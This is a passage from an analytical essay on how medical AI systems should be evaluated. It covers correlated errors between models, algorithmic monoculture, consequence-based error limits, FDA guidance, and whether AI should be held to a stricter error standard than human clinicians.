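Buying the second AI from another company may not help much. Most of the evidence comes from language models answering questions, so it is only a rough guide to software that reads scans. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. In a benchmark of legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

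Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted differed less, at 9.8% and 8.9%, because it also depends on how often each model errs.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is worth:

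independent votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

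Ten people's labels for the same sentences were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. This comparison favors people because the correct answer was the majority label from 100 human annotators.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even larger gap in forecasting. Three models' errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But the human figure comes from earlier research. The gap might be smaller if people and models answered the same questions, because a surprising event makes everyone's forecast wrong in the same direction.

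With three or more raters, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three readers each misread 10 of 100 scans, and every pair has two misread scans in common. All three fail together on two scans if every pair shares the same two, but on none if each pair shares a different two. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, when the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, and some may have had a faulty answer key, which would make every model look wrong.

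### Many institutions, one system

Suppose 100 clinics each use a different reader, and each reader has a 1% chance per year of developing a serious fault that nobody notices. On average, one clinic's reader develops a fault each year. If all 100 clinics use the same AI, with the same 1% chance, the average is still one clinic per year, but typically decades pass without a fault and then all 100 clinics are affected at once. Testing the AI against experts one case at a time can't distinguish these situations.

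Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many institutions "algorithmic monoculture." According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off, even if it is better than any alternative available to each institution, because its errors are correlated across institutions.

The best-known worry is that the same people get rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model and the same job description, 75% would get none.

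Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one, whichever algorithms employers use. Kim and colleagues counted interviews rather than jobs, so their result doesn't contradict this. But the argument doesn't carry over to medicine, where missing one patient's cancer doesn't help another patient get a correct diagnosis. A patient who seeks a second opinion at a hospital with the same AI may get the same diagnosis.

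Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single system may make faults easier to find and remove. This is probably the best reply to the worry about repeated errors. If software overlooks a certain kind of foot fracture, its developer can correct the software once and send the update to every hospital, whereas radiologists who overlook it would each have to learn to look for it. But someone must notice the fault first. A second copy of the AI will give the same answer as the first, so the error has to be found through a different reader, the patient's later history or a test with known answers. An update can also introduce a new fault at every hospital at once.

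Hedden and Raghavan concede that institutions lose information when they all rely on one algorithm instead of several equally good ones. They suggest that combining many algorithms into one could recover that information, though they are unsure whether this is practical. The evidence from language models is discouraging. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian benchmark, at least one of 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

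### Rare extreme errors

Two raters can have the same average error when one is always slightly wrong and the other is usually right but sometimes far off. Suppose four AIs estimate the carbohydrate in meals, and each is as likely to guess too high as too low. The last column gives their IEC against unbiased dietitians with an SD of 10 g. An IEC of 0 means the AI is as good as another dietitian, and lower is better.

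| AI's errors | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 g | 5 g | 5 g | −0.75 |
| 100 g on 5% of meals, otherwise none | 5 g | 22.4 g | 4 |
| Always 10 g | 10 g | 10 g | 0 |
| 100 g on 1% of meals, otherwise none | 1 g | 10 g | 0 |

The first two AIs have the same mean absolute error. For someone who needs one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, the AI that is always 5 g off makes every dose wrong by half a unit. The other AI gets 19 doses out of 20 exactly right and one wrong by 10 units, which could be fatal if it is an overdose.

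The IEC separates these two because squaring gives large errors more weight. But it gives the same score to an AI that is always 10 g off and one that is 100 g off on 1% of meals and exact on the rest. By mean absolute error, the second looks ten times better. Any single average has this problem, because enough perfect answers can offset a terrible one.

A tolerance range has a similar gap. If the rule requires 95% of an AI's differences from the dietitians to fall within 28 g, the other 5% can be any size.

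A small study may also miss rare extreme errors. An AI that is 100 g off on 1% of meals has a 58% chance of making no such error in a 54-meal test, the size of the one in Bern. Outliers like Gemini 2.5 Pro's 484 g estimate for a plate of paella appeared in a test with 26,904 queries.

An error does more damage if nobody has a reason to doubt it. RadLE 2.0, a test of difficult radiology cases, asks for a confidence rating with each diagnosis. A confident wrong answer loses points, while "I don't know" scores zero. In the first version, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists scored 83% and the best model 30%. In RadLE 2.0, the most accurate of 16 models got nearly as many of the 200 cases right as a panel of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. But once the scoring took confidence into account,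 the radiologists got only 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best model 758. The size of that gap depends on how heavily the designers chose to penalise confident mistakes.

### A human and an AI together

If an AI's errors differ from a radiologist's, the two may work better together than two radiologists would. Suppose two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, so both miss 5.5%. An AI misses 15%, but its misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with a radiologist's. With Gorbett and colleagues' general formula, the share that the radiologist and the AI both miss is:

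0.10 × 0.15 + 0.1 × √(0.10 × 0.90) × √(0.15 × 0.85) = 2.6%

Although the AI is the worst of the three readers, it is the best one to pair with another reader. It might well fail an expert-disagreement test, partly because its errors differ from the other readers' errors. However, a clinic that recalls everyone either reader flags also gets both readers' false alarms, so it would need to compare false alarms too.

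Some evidence suggests that AI and human errors differ. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with 35 human readers on the same 30 mammograms. The AI misread seven, and there were six that most of the readers misread, but only one mammogram was in both groups. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 1.3. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, senior radiologists and an AI disagreed on 319 readings. The AI was right in 174 and the radiologists in 145.

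*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* reports that an AI found 57 fractures that radiologists missed, while the radiologists found 37 that the AI missed. The radiologists could consult the AI at any time, so having it available did not prevent those 57 misses. The study's figures include no fracture that both missed, although independent errors would have produced about four, possibly because a fracture that nobody saw was never recorded.

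An AI that is less accurate than radiologists can still help them. In the study of children with brittle bones, the software read 74.8% of examinations correctly and the radiologists 83.4%, but the radiologists reached 90.7% when they could see the software's answers. They read every image without the software first and with it at least eight weeks later, so practice may explain part of the gain. The software's help also changed the kind of error they made. They raised fewer false alarms but marked 77% of individual fractures, down from 80%.

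Agreement between the radiologists also rose, from a kappa of 0.52 to 0.74, partly because they made fewer mistakes. But readers who all consult the same software may also start to share its mistakes. A clinic could keep their errors separate by having the radiologist read each scan before seeing the AI's answer.

A clinic could also divide the scans between the AI and radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a method, studied on 41,469 screening examinations, in which the AI decides alone when it is confident and two radiologists read the rest. This saves more work, but no radiologist sees the AI's confident mistakes.

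### What a fairer test would add

An evaluator can check for all of these differences with the readings most studies already collect, as long as some cases have known answers. The simplest addition is to measure error overlap by comparing the share of cases that the AI and an expert both get wrong with the share that two experts both get wrong. If a hospital plans to use several AIs, the evaluator should also count the cases on which all of them fail, since Chen's results show that comparing AIs in pairs can underestimate that number.

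Researchers can sometimes prove that two AIs share at least some errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two opposite claims, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. Those six pairs prove a shared error without anyone checking the arithmetic, but the other four look the same as pairs where both models are right.

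The evaluator should also report results separately for cases that nearly all experts get right. For radiographs, this would show how often the AI misses fractures that almost any radiologist would find. Ideally, one group of experts would choose these cases and a different group would set the score to beat.

The evaluator can define an extreme error in advance, then report how many occurred and how large the worst was. This takes more cases than most of the food studies had. If an AI makes no extreme errors on 300 randomly chosen meals, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its rate of extreme errors is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, someone who eats three meals a day would still get about 11 extreme errors a year.

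## Setting the limit by what an error does

Whether 11 extreme errors a year are too many depends on what each one does to the person who takes the insulin. A consequence-based limit is an error rate derived from that harm. Medical laboratories have long had to set error limits of some kind, because every blood test is slightly inaccurate.

### How laboratories decide

In 1999, specialists meeting in Stockholm agreed on a five-level ranking of methods for setting the allowable error of a laboratory test. The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine reduced the five levels to three models at a conference in Milan in November 2014.

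The clinical outcome model bases the limit on what a test's errors do to patients. Researchers can study this directly by measuring how patients fare when a test is more or less accurate, as in the experiments behind the 10 g margin for carbohydrate. They can also simulate how many patients an error of a given size would misclassify and what would happen to them.

The biological variation model compares a test's error with the natural variation in a person's blood levels. Suppose someone's sodium level varies from day to day with a standard deviation (SD) of 2 units. A test with an SD of 1 unit raises the total SD to √(2² + 1²), or 2.24 units, an increase of 12%. A test with an SD of 2 units raises it by 41%, and a doctor could easily mistake the extra scatter for a change in the patient.

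The state-of-the-art model sets the limit at the best performance technically achievable, or at the level a certain percentage of laboratories reach.

Jones, Bell and colleagues, in *Applying the Milan models to setting analytical performance specifications*, describe one way to choose among the models. A test with a defined clinical use gets a limit based on outcomes, and a test for a substance that the body regulates, such as sodium, gets one based on biological variation. A test that lacks good information on either gets a limit based on the state of the art. One test can also have several limits. For blood glucose, the Milan organisers suggested using simulations to set the limit for intensive care, and outcome studies to set it for people with type 1 diabetes who test themselves.

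The state-of-the-art model closely resembles the expert-disagreement baseline, since both base the limit on what people in the field already achieve, and the data for both are easy to get. The Milan organisers acknowledged that what is achievable may have no relationship to what patients need, and they preferred the other two models. The expert-disagreement baseline is arguably weaker than the state-of-the-art model, because "state of the art" can at least mean the best laboratories, while a panel may consist of whichever experts were available.

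Natural variation could set a limit for some AI estimates too. If the same lunch and insulin dose affect someone's blood glucose differently from day to day, making an AI's errors in estimating carbohydrates much smaller than that variation would help little. Whether a scan shows cancer does not vary in this way, so an evaluator would have to look at outcomes instead.

### From decisions to an error rate

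To derive a limit from outcomes, an evaluator can work through four steps:

1. List the decisions that depend on the AI's output.
2. Find the errors that would change a decision.
3. Give each kind of wrong decision a cost, in a common unit.
4. Decide how much total cost is acceptable and solve for the error rate.

The second step often shows that an average error is the wrong thing to limit. Suppose doctors start a treatment when a patient's ejection fraction is 40% or lower, and an AI reads 6 percentage points too low. The error doesn't change the treatment of a patient whose true value is 60%, but a patient at 43% gets a treatment they don't need. The evaluator should therefore count the patients whom the error moves across the 40% cutoff.

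*The Role of Adherence Thresholds for Development and Performance Aspects* tries to work backwards from the effects of errors to how accurate a model must be before it is worth using. The model would predict which patients with an irregular heartbeat will skip doses of a blood thinner. The researchers simulated how often blood clots occur at different levels of missed doses, then examined how the model's mistakes would blur the difference in risk between the groups. Finally, they estimated how much a programme to help the flagged patients would save.

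An invented clinic makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It sees 1,000 patients with suspicious moles, 50 of whom have skin cancer, and an AI decides whom to refer to a specialist. An unnecessary referral costs 1 unit. The clinic's doctors consider a missed cancer 20 times as bad. The clinic could instead give everyone a scan that makes almost no errors and costs 0.2 units per patient, or 200 units in total. Leaving aside the price of the software, the AI is worth using only if its errors cost less than the scans:

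(20 × misses) + false alarms < 200

| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI A | 5 | 55 | 94% | 155 |
| AI B | 30 | 30 | 94% | 630 |
| AI C | 5 | 95 | 90% | 195 |
| Refer no one | 50 | 0 | 95% | 1,000 |
| Refer everyone | 0 | 950 | 5% | 950 |

AIs A and B make the same number of errors, but B's errors do four times as much harm. C makes more errors than B but is still within the limit. Referring no one is the most accurate policy in the table, but it does the most harm.

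With 55 false alarms, the clinic has 145 units left for misses, which allows 7 misses among the 50 cancers, or 14%. With 95 false alarms, the tolerable miss rate falls to 10%. The tolerable rate also depends on how many patients have cancer. If 200 of the 1,000 did, an AI with A's error rates would miss 20 cancers and raise about 46 false alarms. Its errors would cost 446 units, so the clinic should buy the scans. None of these calculations use the rate at which dermatologists disagree with each other.

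Many doctors would find it hard to say that a miss is exactly 20 times as bad as a false alarm. It may be easier to ask how likely cancer has to be before they would refer someone. A doctor who refers at a probability of 1 in 21 accepts 20 unnecessary referrals for each cancer found, which implies the same ratio. Decision curve analysis uses this threshold probability, p, to calculate a model's net benefit:

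net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × p ÷ (1 − p)

*A prognostic model incorporating MCP-1 and IL-8 for early risk stratification* compares two models for stroke patients, one of which also uses two blood proteins. At a threshold of 30%, the net benefit was 0.28 with the proteins and 0.19 without them. The difference is equivalent to correctly flagging 9 more patients per 100 with no additional false alarms.

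### Choosing a margin and keeping to it

The same calculation can give a non-inferiority margin. Suppose the clinic's doctors currently miss 4 cancers and raise 55 false alarms, for a total of 135 units. The limit leaves room for three more misses, so an AI with the same number of false alarms could have a margin of 3 in 50, or 6 percentage points. But if the doctors missed 10 cancers, their errors would total 255 units. An AI that matched them would also be over the limit, and would need to miss at least three fewer cancers to meet it.

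Drug researchers use a similar idea to decide how much worse a new drug can be than an existing one. They estimate how much better the existing drug is than a placebo, then set a limit that preserves a chosen share of that benefit, often half.

A percentage margin means little until someone converts it into harm. The 20% margin in the MASAI trial of breast screening, for example, allowed about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the women get in return.

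Small margins can also add up. Suppose a hospital's software misreads 10% of scans, and each replacement is allowed to make up to 10% more errors than the system it replaces. The first replacement could misread 11% of scans, the second 12.1% and the fifth 16.1%, because 10% × 1.1⁵ = 16.1%. Every replacement would pass its test, but the fifth would make 61% more errors than the original system. Statisticians who study drug trials call this biocreep. This is a worst case, since some replacements will be better than their predecessors. A hospital can prevent it by comparing every new system with the original or with a fixed limit.

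AI developers can update a product far more often than drug companies can replace a drug, so the drift could be faster. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a manufacturer can now submit a plan for future changes along with its device and, once the FDA authorises the plan, make those changes without a new application for each one. The law firm King & Spalding, describing an earlier version of the guidance, said that public summaries of these plans should include test methods and acceptance criteria. The criteria would allow the drift if they compared each version only with the last one instead of holding every version to a fixed error rate.

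### Better notes, less agreement

Agreement between human raters can change even when the raters stay the same. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested seven versions of Hyperscribe, software that drafts entries for a patient's record from the audio of medical appointments. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians each independently wrote a weighted checklist of what a good note should contain, and an LLM wrote a third. Each version produced ten notes per case, and another LLM-based program scored them against all three checklists.

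The researchers then checked whether two checklists ranked the ten notes in the same order. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| | Versions 1–4 | Versions 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median score of the notes | 83–84% | 94–95% |
| Tau between two clinicians' checklists | 0.47–0.57 | 0.38–0.43 |
| Tau between a clinician's checklist and the LLM's | 0.34–0.44 | 0.42–0.46 |

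The notes had improved so much that at least a quarter got full marks, and ten nearly perfect notes are hard to rank. Shah and colleagues call this ceiling compression. The clinicians had not become less consistent, since the same checklists were used for every version.

An LLM can go from failing an expert-disagreement test to passing it because the experts agree less with each other. On the third version's notes, the LLM's checklists reached a tau of 0.44 with the clinicians' checklists, well below the 0.57 that the clinicians' checklists reached with each other. On the seventh version's notes, the LLM's tau was slightly lower, at 0.42, but it passed because the clinicians' tau with each other had also fallen to 0.42.

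Shah and colleagues argue that the LLM's checklists also improved, because agreement between the LLM's and the clinicians' checklists held steady or rose while agreement among the clinicians' checklists fell. But they seem to have generated only one LLM checklist per case, so this change may come from the notes too. The clinicians also didn't rank all ten notes themselves, and their rankings might have agreed more or less than their checklists did. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the work.

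A limit based on harm would have stayed the same. If a clinic allows at most one note in 1,000 to omit a drug allergy, that limit is equally strict for good and poor versions of the software.

### How much error an agreement score can hide

An evaluator who can measure only agreement can still ask how large an error could go unnoticed at a given score. *Reliability in evaluator-based tests* (Beckler, Thumser and colleagues, 2018) answered this for people who watch a video of someone moving blocks and record the time of each grasp and release. Three experts each made 300 time measurements, and the average of their answers served as the reference.

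The researchers then simulated 49 kinds of rater by adding errors to the reference. Each kind combined a constant error of zero to six video frames with random errors whose SD was also zero to six frames. For every simulated rater, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha against the reference and the percentage error in the total time of the 50 fastest events. Plotting the two together showed the worst error compatible with each level of agreement, which roughly followed this curve:

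alpha = 1 − 0.637 × (worst error)^1.76

An alpha of 0.985 limits the error to 12%, but an alpha of 0.9 allows about 35%. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good agreement, but extending the curve that far, slightly beyond the simulated range, gives an error of about 52%. Raters with a constant error were the worst, because random errors mostly cancel out in a total.

Beckler and colleagues chose an alpha of 0.985 as their threshold and tried it on five newly trained people. All five scored above 0.9, so the usual rule would have accepted them. The stricter threshold excluded one person, whose error was much larger than the others'.

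The numbers apply only to this task, and "error" here means distance from the experts' average, so it leaves out any bias the experts share.

The 12% limit was also a compromise between keeping errors small and retaining useful data, and was not based on the harm a timing error would do. An evaluator who already has a limit based on an error's consequences could substitute that limit for the 12% and read the required agreement off the curve.

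### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA asked manufacturers of medical devices that use AI to explain how they established their reference standard, how uncertain it is and how they handled unclear or missing results. If the standard relies on clinicians' judgements, manufacturers should also report how many clinicians took part, what information they had, whether they worked blind and how their answers were combined.

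Manufacturers should also assess how much the clinicians varied, and whether that variation is within "commonly accepted standards" for the task. This treats disagreement among experts as a possible weakness in the reference standard rather than as an allowance for AI error. Still, the commonly accepted level of disagreement is itself taken from current practice.

The draft recommends that a device's labelling describe the validation study's main endpoints, including performance criteria fixed in advance, and give confidence intervals and results for important subgroups of patients. Separately, manufacturers should identify possible hazards, including those from users' mistakes, and reduce any unacceptable risk to an acceptable level. A limit based on the consequences of errors would fit into this second process.

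These recommendations are not binding, and the guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising this guidance and drafting guidance on generative AI.

The agency released a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes its proposal to judge a device's risk on two scales, one for how much the device does by itself, up to acting with no supervision, and one for how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. The paper also suggests testing devices somewhat as the medical profession tests doctors, with benchmarks followed by checks in clinical settings.

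Lenz objects that the paper does not discuss how to set the design requirements from which acceptance criteria should follow, a question that arguably comes before the others. The two scales can show which devices need stricter limits, but not what those limits should be. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is also only a request for comments and proposes no change in policy.

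### Slow data, disputed costs and impossible limits

Outcome data can take years to arrive. By the time MASAI reported on interval cancers, a newer version of the software existed. Simulations and decision curves are quicker but rely on assumptions. *The diagnostic value of admission myoglobin for sepsis-induced cardiomyopathy*, a study of a heart complication of severe infection, describes its model's net benefit as theoretical until someone tests it prospectively.

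According to Lenz, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to make this trade in the past. The trade would get devices to patients sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk.

More data won't settle a dispute about how bad each kind of error is. A manager with a long waiting list might consider a missed skin cancer 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, while a patient might say 100 times. But they don't always need to agree on a number. AI B fails at either ratio, so both would reject it. AI A is worth using only if a miss is less than 29 times as bad, so the manager would accept it and the patient would not. To settle that disagreement, they only need to agree on whether the ratio is below 29.

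Experts already trade misses against false alarms when they decide whom to refer. An AI that passes by matching them inherits that trade-off, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately, so adopting the expert-disagreement baseline to avoid this argument still means accepting a trade-off.

Some limits based on biological variation are so strict that no method on the market meets them, according to Westgard, a website for laboratory professionals. The Milan organisers answered that if patients need better quality than the best laboratories can achieve, the technology has to improve.

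That is a reasonable goal for developers, but it doesn't help someone who needs an answer today. In the Bern study, the app and the dietitians both missed the 10 g margin on most meals, and people with diabetes can't wait for a better method before they eat. When every available method fails the limit, a patient can only choose the least harmful one, which still requires comparing the AI with people. The limit remains useful to developers because it shows how far the best available method falls short.

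## Whether a machine may be held to a stricter standard than a person

When a hospital in Copenhagen started using an AI to diagnose knee arthritis from X-rays, the software misdiagnosed the first patient, according to a local expert. The team had spent almost a year planning and had checked the software against the department's own specialists, but this one error made them sceptical. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how, at a morning conference in February 2022, the team asked their colleagues how often people may make mistakes when reporting on knee arthritis, and then how often an AI may.

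| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate that 44 staff would accept | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| Error rate in earlier research, compared with experts | 10–14% | 13% |

The staff set their limit for human error at about the rate people achieve, but set their limit for AI so low that the human readers would have failed it too. The software's error on the first patient was also weak evidence against it, because an AI that is wrong 13% of the time has a 13% chance of being wrong about the first patient it sees.

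The survey was informal. Secretaries and administrators answered as well as radiologists, and the researchers didn't record who was who. Everyone answered the question about people first, which may have influenced their answer about AI. The statistical significance of the result also depends on the exclusion of one answer. Lenskjold and colleagues left out a 45th respondent, who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would have shrunk the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3 and raised the p-value from the published 0.002 to roughly 0.08.

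Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024), in *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital where an AI was already reading mammograms alongside radiologists. These women were also much readier to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer. Most felt that people naturally make mistakes but that technology in healthcare should not, though a few said that neither could be right every time. Only 16 of the 63 women invited took part, and the interviewer asked directly if it would matter whether a doctor or an AI missed the cancer, which may have encouraged them to draw a distinction.

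How strict people are can depend on what the AI is for. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025), 52% of 122 Australian dermatologists wanted AI diagnostic aids for their own use to be at least as good as the best dermatologist, while 38% wanted the same of AI that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma. Only 16% of those invited responded.

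Patients may also care less about who makes a decision when they have to weigh that against other factors. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, people with macular disease ranked different ways of deciding on their treatment. The error rate and a second check mattered much more to them than whether a human or an AI decided, even though several commented that nobody should use AI at all.

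These results complicate the expert-disagreement argument, which assumes that people tolerate a certain amount of error in practice, because some people seem to tolerate it only from other people. Anyone defending the argument therefore has to show that the same tolerance should apply to machines, and opponents have to show that the difference is more than a prejudice. It could be a prejudice, since *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes an experiment in which people abandoned an algorithm more readily than a human forecaster after seeing both make the same error, even when the algorithm had the better record.

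### The case for equal standards

The argument for treating people and machines alike runs:

1. Health services owe patients good results, whoever or whatever produces them.
2. A given error does the same harm whether a person or an AI makes it.
3. Refusing an AI that is as good as current care leaves patients no better off, and sometimes leaves them with no care at all.
4. So an AI should have to meet the standard that people meet, and no higher one.

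The first premise leaves out some of what patients want. The Swedish women also valued a radiologist's intuition, empathy and understanding of context. But a hospital can give patients a person to talk to without requiring the software that reads the scan to make fewer errors.

The third premise is strongest where experts are scarce. Suppose 1,000 people in a region have a cancer that a scan would show, but the region has enough radiologists to read only 600 of their scans in time. The radiologists catch 90% of cancers and an AI catches 80%. The radiologists find 540 cancers. If the AI reads the other 400 scans, it finds another 320. A rule that the AI must be as accurate as a radiologist would leave those 320 people undiagnosed.

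A region with cheap AI software has less reason to train radiologists, so a stopgap that is better than nothing today could still be in use when the region might otherwise have had something better. The AI's false alarms would also need attention from specialists the region lacks.

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) go further in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, arguing that a less accurate AI can be the right choice if it is cheaper or faster. They propose comparing the AI with the "best, reasonably available" human, which in practice often means the person it replaced. The country's best specialist can't read every scan, and comparing the AI with a poor doctor would set the standard too low.

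Mainz and colleagues use sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, to show why speed matters. In their hypothetical group of 100 patients, doctors misjudge 10, including five whose sepsis they miss. Those five die, as do 10 others whom the doctors diagnose correctly but too late. An AI misjudges 20 patients, including 10 whose sepsis it misses, but it detects the other cases early enough to save those patients. If everyone it misses dies, there are 10 deaths with the AI, compared with 15 with the doctors. Mainz and colleagues call this a lower standard for AI, but it is lower only for accuracy.

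The argument from cost needs more care, because the patients who bear the extra errors may not be the ones who benefit from the savings. Mainz and colleagues imagine a hospital that accepts slightly worse diagnosis of stomach cancer and spends the savings on treating broken ankles. Many ethicists would object even if the total benefit were larger. The argument is easier to defend when the hospital accepts more errors in diagnosing a mild disease and spends the savings on treating a serious one.

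Even if all the premises are true, AI that is no worse than people may not be good enough. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill opposes a similar argument about transparency: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The same inference is doubtful for errors, because someone can want fewer errors from both radiologists and software.

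### The case for a stricter standard

Supporters of a stricter standard usually point out that an AI serves far more patients than a doctor does, that nobody is accountable for its errors in the same way, that patients often haven't agreed to its use, and that its developers may be able to improve it more than people can improve themselves.

Scale is a weaker reason than it seems for holding software to a stricter standard than a person. Software that misses 10% of cancers in 100 hospitals harms more people than one radiologist with the same miss rate, but it replaces the radiologists in all 100 hospitals. If they also missed 10%, the total number of missed cancers stays the same. Two of the Swedish women gave a stronger version of the argument, that an AI's errors are systematic, so one fault can harm many patients. This is a better reason for larger tests, close monitoring and a way to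 switch the software off than for requiring a lower average error rate.

Improving accuracy costs less per patient when it benefits more patients. Suppose spending £1 million cuts the error rate by one percentage point. That would prevent 10,000 errors at £100 each for software that reads a million scans, but only 100 errors at £10,000 each for a group of radiologists who read 10,000. English negligence law already weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk it reduces, so it seems fair to expect more of a developer who can prevent errors at a lower cost.

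Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, argue that a higher standard for AI need not be an unfair double standard, because people can hold a doctor responsible for a mistake but cannot hold an AI responsible. They are writing about how well a decision-maker can explain a diagnosis, and their argument is harder to apply to error rates. Accountability reduces the harm from missed cancers, for example, only if it makes people more careful or gets patients compensation.

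Patients harmed by an AI's error may have difficulty getting compensation. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) discusses guidance that a group of legal experts published in July 2026. A doctor who reasonably relied on an AI's wrong answer can argue that they weren't negligent. The patient could try to sue the developer, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective products, and software that isn't built into a physical device may not count as a product. The Law Commission plans to review that definition. A patient treated by an NHS trust has some protection, because the trust keeps its own duty of care and probably can't escape it by blaming a defective tool.

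Patients can also go without compensation when a careful doctor makes an error. But if a radiologist misses an obvious fracture, the court can ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen it, whereas if an AI misses it, the court may ask only whether it was reasonable to rely on the AI.

Changing who pays would address this more directly than demanding fewer errors. *Liability Standards for Medical Robotics and AI* (2022) recommends strict liability when an AI replaces a physician and a less stringent rule when it assists one. Under strict liability, a patient doesn't have to prove negligence. Brookings' *When medical robots fail* adds that strict liability gives companies a reason to keep improving their products and discourages them from automating a job too early.

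If patients haven't consented to an AI's errors, that is mainly a reason to ask for their consent. Patients rarely choose the radiologist who reads their scan, so they haven't agreed to that person's error rate either. But most patients know that a doctor will read it and may not know that an AI will. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English doctors should tell patients when an AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment. Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence* suggests letting patients choose between human and machine advice. The objection that patients didn't consent largely disappears for those who can choose, but it keeps some force in emergencies and wherever the hospital has no human reader.

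The remaining argument for a stricter standard is that machines can do better, since an AI doesn't get tired and its developer can retrain it on thousands of cases. But as Lenskjold and colleagues point out, regulators usually approve medical AI in a fixed form, so the version in a hospital can't learn from its mistakes as a new colleague would. A hospital that rejects today's AI because a better one is possible still has to use whatever is available today. The prospect of improvement is a good reason to make approval temporary or to tighten the limit over time, but not to refuse an AI that would already help.

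### Whether anyone accepts the experts' disagreement

It is not clear that society has accepted how much experts vary, though much of the case for equal standards relies on that idea. A patient usually sees one opinion and can't tell that another expert would have given a different one. The insurance executives in Kahneman's example greatly underestimated how much their underwriters differed, so they had hardly agreed to it. English breast screening pays for two readers and settles their disagreements by arbitration, which would make little sense if one reader's decision were considered good enough.

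Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue in *Noise* (2021) that such variation is unfair as well as inaccurate, because people in the same situation get different outcomes depending on who judges them. In one study they cite, asylum cases were assigned to American judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%, so an applicant's chances depended heavily on which judge heard the case.

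One reply is that assigning judges at random can be fair, since every applicant has the same chance of getting the lenient one. That is better than giving lenient judges to favoured applicants. But lotteries are most defensible when there isn't enough of something for everyone, and a correct decision for one applicant doesn't take one away from another.

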